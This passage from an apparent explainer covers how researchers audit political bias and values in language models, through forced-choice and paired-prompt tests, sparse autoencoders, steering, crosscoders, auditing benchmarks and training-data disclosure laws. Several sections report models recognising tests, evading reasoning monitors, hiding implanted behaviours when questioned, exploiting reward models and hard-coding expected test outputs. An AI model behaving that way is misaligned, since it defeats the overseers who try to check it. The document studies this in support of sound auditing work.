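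The two findings are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, misspellings, different wordings and different option labels, and even when the questions were placed inside long programming tasks. But every version required a choice between two options, and a model that ranks countries consistently when forced to choose may still decline to rank them when allowed to decline. The stability checks are also less demanding than they sound, because they measure correlation across a whole set of outcomes. If a set includes both a kayak and an asteroid impact, the correlation will be high even if close comparisons change.

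The disagreement is about whether to count the model's forced choices or its statement that all lives are equal. Developers may have trained GPT-4o to make that statement, in which case the forced choices reveal a preference that the training didn't remove. Or the preference may only be a way of breaking ties, with no effect when the model has another option. An auditor could give the model a practical task, such as dividing a limited supply of medicine between hospitals in two countries, and check whether the split is even. Until someone runs such a test on GPT-4o, it is too strong to claim either that it values a Japanese life at ten American ones or that it values all lives equally.

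### Free-form answers and a judge

Free-form tests are closer to how people use chatbots. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models do 77 kinds of writing task, such as opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 political issues. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the team classified about 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral and compared them with the parties' positions. No model clearly matched one party, and most were near the middle. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, stood out on migration, crime and gender.

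This study measures models against the range of positions held by Swedish parties, so a model in the middle might seem left-wing or right-wing in another country. A model could also end up in the middle either by writing balanced texts, as GPT mostly did, or by siding with the left on some issues and the right on others.

OpenAI built its own free-form test, which it describes in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, mostly drawn from American politics and culture. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays, and the charged conservative one describes the country as "being invaded". Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

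- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for one
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The highest scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions raised the scores more than charged conservative ones. The overall score measures faults but not political direction, so a reader can't tell from it whether a model leans left or right.

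OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because most conversations aren't about politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, almost 10% of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

### Paired prompts

Anthropic tests for even treatment with pairs of opposing requests, much as Amayuelas and colleagues did. In one pair from *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), one request concerns Democratic healthcare policies and the other Republican ones. If a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it gets a low score for even-handedness. Anthropic separately measures how often models refuse and how often they acknowledge opposing views. It used 1,350 pairs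 on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge:

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

Anthropic had recently added instructions to Claude's system prompt telling it to behave in the even-handed way that the test measured. GPT-5 had no system prompt, so part of its gap with Claude may come from Claude's instructions rather than from the weights. But Gemini also had no system prompt and scored highest, so a high score doesn't require one.

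Using a Claude model to judge Claude is a concern, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The high agreement between the two models suggests that the grading is consistent, but both could miss the same problems. They disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

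In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude 5.5 models scored 99% for even-handedness. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, says that the pages the site checked don't state how many prompt pairs Anthropic used or which model judged them. The site ran 36 pairs of its own through two of the models, and an outside judge found 34 to 36 of them even-handed. That sample is too small to check Anthropic's claim, because even a model that passes all 36 could, at 95% confidence, fail up to about 8% of such pairs.

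### Each developer chose its own standard

OpenAI based its test on its Model Spec, and Anthropic's test reflects character traits that the company has trained into Claude since 2024. Developers who train a model towards a standard and then test it against that standard should expect good results. Edwards (2025) argued in the Ars Technica article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* that OpenAI's paper is about something other than its stated goal of objectivity. Several of the listed faults support this, since they concern how the chatbot treats the user's opinions rather than whether it describes the issue fairly.

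Anthropic's standard could penalise a model for accurately reporting that the evidence favours one side, because its judge looks for similarly strong evidence in both answers. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

Tests sometimes disagree about a model. GPT-5 did well on OpenAI's test but came fifth of six on Anthropic's. Grok 4 was among the most even-handed models on Anthropic's test, while Grok was the outlier in the Swedish study. The versions and settings differed, but those last two tests also measure different things. A model can help both sides equally when they ask for help and still take a side when it writes about migration without being told which side to argue.

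Users' perceptions can also serve as the standard for judging slant. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. These perceptions matter for trust, but users may mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. The choice of standard also matters for US federal rules on unbiased AI.

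Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can run its test on any model they can question. A fairer comparison would run every developer's test on every model under the same settings, with judges from several companies.

### What answers can't show about causes

Like DeepSeek's refusals, a lean could come from any stage of training, even if it is measured perfectly. It could also come from the system prompt, which Anthropic says can make a substantial difference. An auditor who questions a chatbot on its website therefore measures the weights and the hidden instructions together. Comparing a model's stances with its training data, as Ceron and colleagues did, requires access to that data.

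A refusal reveals even less about what the model has learned. *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be…* (Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) studied hateful sentences with the name of the targeted group removed. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 refused to fill in the missing name. The researchers then used the open weights to calculate how strongly the other words in each sentence raised the probability of each group's name. By this measure, Gemma 2 had substantial antisemitic and Islamophobic associations despite its refusals.

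A model can associate a group with a conspiracy theory without endorsing the theory. If it has learned which group the theory targets, it will connect the two, just as it connects the Holocaust with Jews in the researchers' factual example. But the result shows that a model's refusal to answer is poor evidence that it has no such associations.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also answer differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and sometimes told the researchers so. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, a finding quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

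These two findings are worse together than separately. Researchers often detect test awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers an earlier model, uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. A model could stop writing down such reasoning and still adapt its answers to the test. OpenAI also cautions there that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account.

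OpenAI's evidence comes from safety tests, so it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra changes its political answers when it recognises a questionnaire. But the Political Compass Test would be easy to recognise, because its propositions have been online for years and many papers discuss them. A request for help with a blog post looks much more like ordinary use.

An auditor could compare a model's stances in the two settings, but a difference wouldn't prove that the model had recognised the test. Röttger and colleagues found large differences between multiple-choice and free-form answers in GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, and the change of format alone could explain them. A better experiment would keep the request the same and vary only the clues that it is part of a test. Auditors who suspect that someone has hidden a behaviour can also use AI agents to search for it.

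Real conversations largely avoid the problem because the users aren't running a test. That makes OpenAI's sample of ChatGPT traffic valuable, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis without access to the conversations.

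## Searching for values inside the weights

An auditor can't read a model's values directly from its weights, because any leaning is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes. She therefore usually studies the model's activations, the numbers that the weights produce from a particular text. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which many researchers study, has 32 layers, and each one produces 4,096 numbers for every token.

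### Splitting activity into features

Individual numbers in these lists are hard to interpret too, because a model usually represents more concepts than it has numbers. Suppose a tiny model has only two numbers with which to represent three topics:

- tax is (1, 0)
- immigration is (−0.5, 0.87)
- schools are (−0.5, −0.87)

A negative first number could mean immigration or schools, so an auditor needs both numbers to identify the topic. This arrangement, which researchers call superposition, works well only if few texts deal with two topics at once.

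A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate topics. Movva and colleagues used one on the differences between written answers, but auditors can also train one on a model's own activity. *LangFIR* (2026), a paper about controlling which language a model writes in, gives the usual equations:

f = ReLU(W_enc × x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec × f + b_dec

Here x is the model's activity, and f lists how strongly each feature is present. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second equation uses the features to rebuild the activity as x̂. Training adjusts the tables of numbers W_enc and W_dec and the constants b_enc and b_dec to bring x̂ close to x while keeping most of the strengths in f at zero. It can keep them at zero by penalising the total strength or by keeping only the K strongest features.

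In the example, the autoencoder could measure how far the activity points in each topic's direction. For the activity (1, 0), tax scores 1 and the other topics score −0.5, which ReLU changes to 0. Multiplying the tax direction by 1 gives back (1, 0). But if a text were about both tax and immigration, the activity would be (0.5, 0.87), and this autoencoder would score each topic at half its true strength.

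As in Movva and colleagues' study, each feature gets its name afterwards, from the texts in which it is strongest.

### Testing a feature by steering

A feature's name is only a guess. A feature that is strong in speeches about border security might respond to the subject, an angry tone or a list of statistics. Researchers test the guess by steering, which means adding the feature to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use this formula:

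New activity = activity + α × s × d

Here d is the feature's direction, and s is the greatest strength the feature reached in the texts used to train the autoencoder. An α of 1 therefore adds the feature at that strength, and a negative α subtracts it. If the model's writing changes in line with the feature's name, the name is probably right.

Researchers can also steer with a direction found without an autoencoder. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta trained to act as an assistant. She then trained a linear probe to predict the author's party from the 4,096 numbers that make up the model's activity at layer 18. The probe is a formula with one coefficient for each number, and the coefficients also define a direction. For a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic one, the probe scored the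 Republican tweet higher about 94% of the time.

When Tam simply asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and the probe had the advantage of learning from labelled tweets. Still, the activity clearly contains a lot of information about party.

Steering along this direction changed the model's political writing. When steered left, it completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a more equitable system, and when steered right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers". But steering right also produced a defense of enlarging the Supreme Court, which is usually a Democratic proposal. Some steered answers contained quotations attributed to real politicians that Tam couldn't trace.

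Removing the direction didn't reliably make the model neutral either. Some completions still leaned left, while another called Medicare for All a step back for patient care. Tam suggests that the model may represent partisanship along several directions, or that later layers may restore what she removed. An auditor who deleted one partisan direction therefore couldn't assume that the model was neutral.

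### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

Tam knew in advance that she was looking for partisanship. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for may have to search through more than 100,000 features. Model diffing narrows the search to what one model has and another lacks, much as a programmer reviews only the lines changed since the last version. Earlier studies mostly compared a model with its own fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two models with different designs from different companies, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

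The researchers used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activity of two models from one set of features. First they ran the same texts through both models and paired the activity from the middle layers. The models don't always divide text in the same way. One might treat "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9", so the researchers matched corresponding stretches of text and used the activity at the last token of each. They collected 100 million pairs, half from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots.

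An ordinary crosscoder lets every feature help reconstruct both models' activations. It is poor at finding differences between the models because training favours features that reduce the error for both. Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated-feature crosscoder reserves 5% of its 131,072 features for Llama and 5% for Qwen, and both models use the rest.

Training then minimises this loss:

Loss = |x_L − x̂_L|² + |x_Q − x̂_Q|² + 0.03 × (auxiliary loss)

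The first term is the error in reconstructing Llama's activations from the shared features and those reserved for Llama, and the second is the same error for Qwen. The auxiliary loss revives features that have stopped activating. Suppose representing a concept would reduce each model's error by 4. A shared feature could then reduce the total error by 8, while a feature reserved for Qwen could reduce it by only 4. Training therefore tends to put concepts that both models have in the shared features, leaving the reserved features for concepts specific to one model.

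To name the features, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.1 the ten texts in which each one was strongest. They counted a feature as interpretable if a judge, using only Claude's description, could tell those texts from random ones at least 80% of the time. They also had Claude flag features that might involve harmful content, bias or censorship. The numbers fell as follows:

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct |
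|---|---|---|
| Reserved features | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Still active after training | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged for a closer look | 251 | 351 |

Each model pair took about two days of computing on a few specialised chips, plus roughly 500,000 requests to Claude. A well-funded auditor could afford this, but a volunteer probably couldn't.

### Chinese and American features

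Qwen's reserved set contained a feature that the researchers call Chinese Communist Party alignment. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When they added the feature, the model wrote propaganda, and when they subtracted it, the answer became more truthful. They also found narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's foreign lending. Llama's reserved set contained a feature for American exceptionalism, and adding it turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of American superiority.

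The researchers tested the two main features on 30 questions each, and Claude rated the answers. The Chinese feature moved Qwen's answers in both directions, and adding the American one steadily increased Llama's praise of the United States. Neither feature had much effect in the other model. When the questions were about other countries, the steered models' answers still mentioned China or the United States, so the features don't seem to represent propaganda or national pride in general.

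The researchers needed steering to learn which side the Chinese feature favoured. Claude's description of the feature, based on the texts, mentions Chinese human rights issues, political dissent and the persecution of activists, but a critic of the Chinese government would write about those subjects too.

As another check, the researchers trained a separate formula to translate directions from one model to the other. They steered one model with the original feature and the other with its translation, then had Claude compare the results. The political features got the top exclusivity score, meaning the translated version behaved completely differently. But so did a Qwen feature for leap-year calculations and a Llama feature for hiking trails. Llama can presumably discuss leap years, so a top score doesn't mean the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken make the same point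 about their Chinese feature, which they describe as a direction with no direct counterpart in Llama.

### False positives and missed features

Most of the flagged features were unrelated to national politics. Llama had 351, of which 141 concerned sexual content and 96 concerned violence. Qwen's reserved set also had features for sexual content, violence and hacking. The two models refuse dangerous requests in similar ways, so many of these features are probably false positives, although the models may also produce the same refusals through different internal mechanisms.

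The researchers measured the trade-off on artificial data where they knew which concepts belonged to only one model. The dedicated-feature crosscoder found more of those concepts than an ordinary crosscoder but usually gave more false alarms. The researchers consider this acceptable for a first screening, since an auditor can test the flagged features and discard false alarms, but can't test features the crosscoder missed.

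The crosscoder can also miss real differences. In three training runs with different random starting points, the general Chinese feature appeared every time, but the American and Taiwan features each appeared only twice. An auditor who trained only one crosscoder might have reported that Llama had no feature for American exceptionalism.

Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find political features because earlier research had described censorship in Chinese models. Their second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model, is better evidence that the method can find features that researchers don't expect. It found a feature in the OpenAI model for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Adding this feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Subtracting it stopped many refusals, though the model then mostly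 invented the text it was supposed to quote. The comparison also found a Chinese Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so this is only a partial replication.

As with DeepSeek R1's refusals, the weights don't show which stage of training produced these features, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about it.

The method also finds only differences between models. If two models support the same immigration policy and represent it in similar ways, the crosscoder will tend to put that position among the 117,964 shared features, which a search for differences excludes. This is a serious gap in an audit of political values. All eight models that Löhr and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test leaned left and libertarian, so comparing any two of them could easily miss what they have in common. An auditor could search the shared features too,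 but would again have to sort through a huge number of them.

An auditor may not need the weights to find differences that show in models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts and had another language model describe how their answers differed. This did about as well as a method that ran the answers through a sparse autoencoder in a separate model. Both methods recognised a model trained to give risky financial advice but missed one trained to assume that its user was a woman, because the assumption hardly ever showed in its answers. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed it, but they didn't test this.

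### Audits with a known answer

None of these studies can measure how many important values the auditors missed, because nobody has a complete list of a commercial model's values. Researchers can get around this by training a behaviour into a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues ran such a test with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the reward models that score its answers. Three of four teams discovered this hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could inspect the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model. The result suggests that fuller access helps, but four teams is a very small sample. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, we also can't tell how much looking inside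 the model helped.

Human teams are also hard to reuse, since they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. AuditBench uses an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh each time. The agent investigated 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours. Some of the behaviours resemble political values, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or scepticism about laws regulating AI. Others include flattering the user and inventing citations. The researchers also trained the models not to admit their implanted behaviour when asked.

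The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run it could make ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the implanted behaviour. This is a fairly generous standard, because a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to find out which one was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary questioning alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. This tool used a second model to write many varied text openings, which the target model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. It needed no access to the target's internal activity.

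Most tools that did use the model's internal activity helped much less. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, and steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%. The steered models often reported problems they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

Looking inside the model helped in some cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs by questioning alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about specific laws. With an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activity in words, it succeeded in 14. But with the best black-box tools it succeeded in 15, so it didn't need access to the model's activity.

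In other cases the agent had good evidence but didn't use it. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The autoencoder found features for the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and didn't discover the faked solutions. Sheshadri and colleagues distinguish between a tool that produces a useful clue and an investigator who draws the right conclusion from it. Stronger agents may use such clues better, since the agent in this test was Claude Haiku 4.5, already a small model at the time.

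How the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model made a large difference. Models that had learned it from documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than those that had learned it from example conversations. Some models had also been trained more effectively not to admit the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall but in more than 80% on the models trained on documents, so its overall rate depends heavily on the mix of models.

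All five of AuditBench's white-box tools examined the target model by itself, without comparing it with the original Llama 3.3 70B. An auditor with both models could look for what the extra training had changed, so these results don't establish that white-box access is of little use.

### Implanted behaviours and ordinary values

That kind of comparison can be very effective. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as teaching them false facts about baking. They ran unrelated web texts through each model and its original version, subtracted one model's activity from the other's, and averaged the difference over the first few tokens. The average difference often corresponded to words about the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding it to the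 model's activity produced text much like the fine-tuning data.

An AI agent with this information identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models after asking at most five questions. An agent without it identified the purpose for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions. One of the models had acquired a love of cats from lists of numbers, as in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, and reading the data could not reveal this. The difference in activity pointed to the word "cat", and the agent identified the preference without asking any questions.

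The method works so well partly because the training was so narrow. If every example is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by leaning towards baking all the time, even when it reads something else. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left few traces or none. Absorbing a political leaning from millions of varied web pages is more like this broad training than the baking example, so the 91% figure is probably a poor guide to an auditor's chance of finding such a leaning.

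Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, also argue that models built for testing may be poor substitutes for real ones. They suggest testing methods on Qwen3's censorship of Chinese politics, which comes from the developer's own training. This test is more realistic, so the crosscoder's discovery of a Chinese feature in Qwen is more valuable than another success on an implanted behaviour. But the developer probably trained in the censorship on purpose too, so it may be easier to find than a leaning that the model picked up gradually from ordinary text.

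Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, someone can plant certain behaviours that no practical test will detect. For some types of model, this is true even if the tester has full access to the weights.

A second study of partisanship in Llama 3.1 8B comes closest to examining a value absorbed from ordinary data. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base model and the Instruct version. The base model took sides, but not always the same side. It wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster and that abortion access should be a right. The Instruct version gave balanced summaries of both.

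Tam used a sparse autoencoder trained on the congressional tweets to pick out five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. These features were occasionally active in the base model, but all five stayed at zero in the Instruct version for all 84 sentences. She then steered both models with two of the features. Adding the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct version still described them neutrally.

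Tam concludes that the later training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the model's writing. The best evidence is her other experiment, in which pushing the Instruct version along the whole partisan direction did make it take sides. She also points out that steering with a feature moved both models' scores on the partisan scale by the same amount, but this is weak evidence because she had added the same quantity to each model, so the scores had to move equally. Her results also come from a single small model and a few features she chose by hand.

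An auditor could easily mistake the partisan scores for political positions. On average, the Instruct version scored 0.169, on the Republican side of the scale, although its answers were balanced. About two-thirds of this score came from a constant that the autoencoder had learned from the tweets. The feature that contributed most responded to writing style, specifically numbered points and formal language, which were apparently more common in Republican tweets.

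An auditor could also make the opposite mistake. If she ran ordinary questions through the Instruct version and saw no active political feature, she might report that the model had no partisan leanings to worry about. Tam's steering experiments suggest that she would have to steer the model's activations, and perhaps compare the model with the base model, before drawing that conclusion.

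## What disclosure rules make developers reveal

Most of the studies described so far were possible because a developer chose to release its data or weights. Outsiders have neither for the leading commercial models, so they depend on what the developers write about their data, voluntarily or because a law requires it.

### Voluntary documentation

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The dataset's creators would explain why they made it, what it contains, who collected and labelled it, and how they cleaned it. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a finished model's intended uses, its limits and its test results for different groups of people. A datasheet for the ratings file in the word-score program could record who the raters were, which the code and weights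 do not.

Few developers document their models this thoroughly. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, examined models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, as of June 2024. Of 456,545 usable models, 15.9% came with test results and only 2.2% documented risks, biases or limitations. In a smaller set of 7,902 well-described open-source models, developers who reported test results were also more likely to document risks. But among 789 models that competed on a popular leaderboard, developers of higher-scoring models were less likely to document risks. The study can't show why, but one plausible reason is that the leaderboard rewarded accuracy and gave no credit for disclosing biases.

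The largest companies have also become less open, at least by one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores major developers on 100 indicators. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall comes from new indicators and newly included companies, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

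### California's training data law

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians or substantially modifies one, including by fine-tuning, and it covers releases since January 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists the 12 subjects that the summary must cover:

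- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- how many data points they contain, in ranges if necessary
- what types of data points they contain, including the types of labels
- whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
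- whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data
- when the data were collected, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Four of the subjects on the list bear on values, though the list doesn't include political or moral content. An auditor could learn from the sources and labels whose texts and judgements shaped the model. Cleaning includes filtering out some kinds of text, and synthetic data can carry traits from the model that generated it.

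OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all 12 subjects in five short paragraphs. The sources are public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The company gives the size as "trillions of tokens of textual, image, audio, and audiovisual content". It describes its cleaning as "a variety of techniques" for improving its models' performance and accuracy. OpenAI published one summary for all its systems, so readers can't use it to compare them.

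Anthropic's longer summary lists four types of data: text, images, human preference data, and safety and adversarial data. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, thinks it may be the best of the three from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but that it still falls short of what the law requires. The summary gives the size of the data as "billions of tokens", although Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. It refers readers to each model's system card for the collection period, but Johnston found no such period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7.

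xAI's summary also names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

A reader could learn almost nothing about a model's values from these documents. Fine-tuning on WildChat made Bhatia and colleagues' small Llama model more neutral on immigration, while fine-tuning on Alpaca made it more supportive. If a developer used one of these datasets, a summary as detailed as OpenAI's would mention user conversations for WildChat or synthetic data for Alpaca, and OpenAI's already mentions both. Anthropic's reference to human preference data at least confirms that raters' judgements were used in training, but an auditor would need to know who the raters were and what instructions they had.

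The law has no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that, according to a legislative analysis, the state would likely enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and that the state's Justice Department has asked for money for enforcement. But nobody can enforce the law consistently until someone settles how detailed a high-level summary has to be.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, the company behind Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026.

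The refusal was narrower than some headlines suggested. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal as finding that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but to get an injunction the company had to show that it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* likewise notes that the judge didn't rule the law constitutional.

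xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the case in his court. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard argument on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reports that it hadn't published a decision by November 28. The court is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so even a ruling for California would leave the constitutional claims open. Meanwhile developers still have to publish their summaries.

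xAI's first claim concerns property. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay for private property that it takes, and trade secrets can count as property. According to Goodwin (2026), xAI considers the number of tokens it uses, the types of data it selects and any source more specific than the internet as a whole to be trade secrets, which lose their value once competitors can read them. It later argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California answers that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a single secret it would have to publish. Bernal had a similar objection. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

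xAI's second claim is that California is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. If the court treats the summary like other compelled speech, it will apply strict scrutiny, which requires California to show that the law is closely fitted to a compelling interest. California argues that the summary is a factual statement about a product, which courts judge by an easier test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summary to an ingredient label. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief supporting California, which argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about AI systems.

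California's lawyers also appeal to the public's interest in bias, arguing that people can use the summaries to compare systems and judge where a system's biases might come from. The published summaries give this argument little support. OpenAI's mostly describes whether the company bought its data, produced it or received it from others, with little detail about what the data contains.

xAI's third claim, that the law is unconstitutionally vague, identifies the real difficulty. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* explains that xAI doesn't know whether it may give "the Internet" as a source or must name, for example, the Library of Congress. If "the Internet" is enough, the company loses no secrets and the public learns nothing about bias. If California can demand a list of websites, the public would learn something useful, but xAI's claim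 to be losing a secret would also be much stronger. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

### The EU's summary of training content

The European Union's AI Act requires a similar summary from providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the models behind chatbots. Here the European Commission specified the form, in a template published in July 2025. *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline".

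The template has three parts. The first identifies the model and gives the size of its training data within broad bands. The second covers public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and any other sources. The third covers how the provider respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content.

The size bands are too wide to be much use. For text, the top one is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Maynard compared 11 summaries in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and found six in that band, including those for Grok 4.5 and a model with only 3 billion weights. The questions about sources separated the models better. Meta, OpenAI and xAI reported using every kind of source listed, while Apertus used only public datasets.

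The most promising question for an audit of values is the one about the most relevant domain names that the provider crawled. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, describes the requirement as a list of the top 10% of domains but notes that the Commission hadn't made clear how to measure the top 10%. With such a list, an auditor could repeat part of Ceron and colleagues' work and see which news sites a model had learned from.

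OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the websites it used only by type, including research and patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services, "community and general-interest sites" and regional portals. It doesn't name any domains, and a reader can't tell whether the crawl included newspapers. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) describes its sources in almost as general terms but does name X as one of them. This is useful to know because posts on X are a plausible source of political leanings, but xAI doesn't give their share of the data.

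OpenAI and xAI gave better answers to the question about synthetic data. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated training data for GPT-6 Astra, and xAI names Grok 4.3. An auditor could test those models for traits they may have passed on. But both companies also used other models that they don't name. The template also has no field for which models wrote the preferred and rejected answers in preference data, the detail that helped explain Olmo 3's sycophancy.

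xAI's EU summary also bears on its California lawsuit. The company has now published a size band, several types of data and two named sources, X and the coding tool Cursor, so it can't easily maintain that every disclosure of this kind would destroy its secrets. It could still argue that California might demand more than the EU did.

### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

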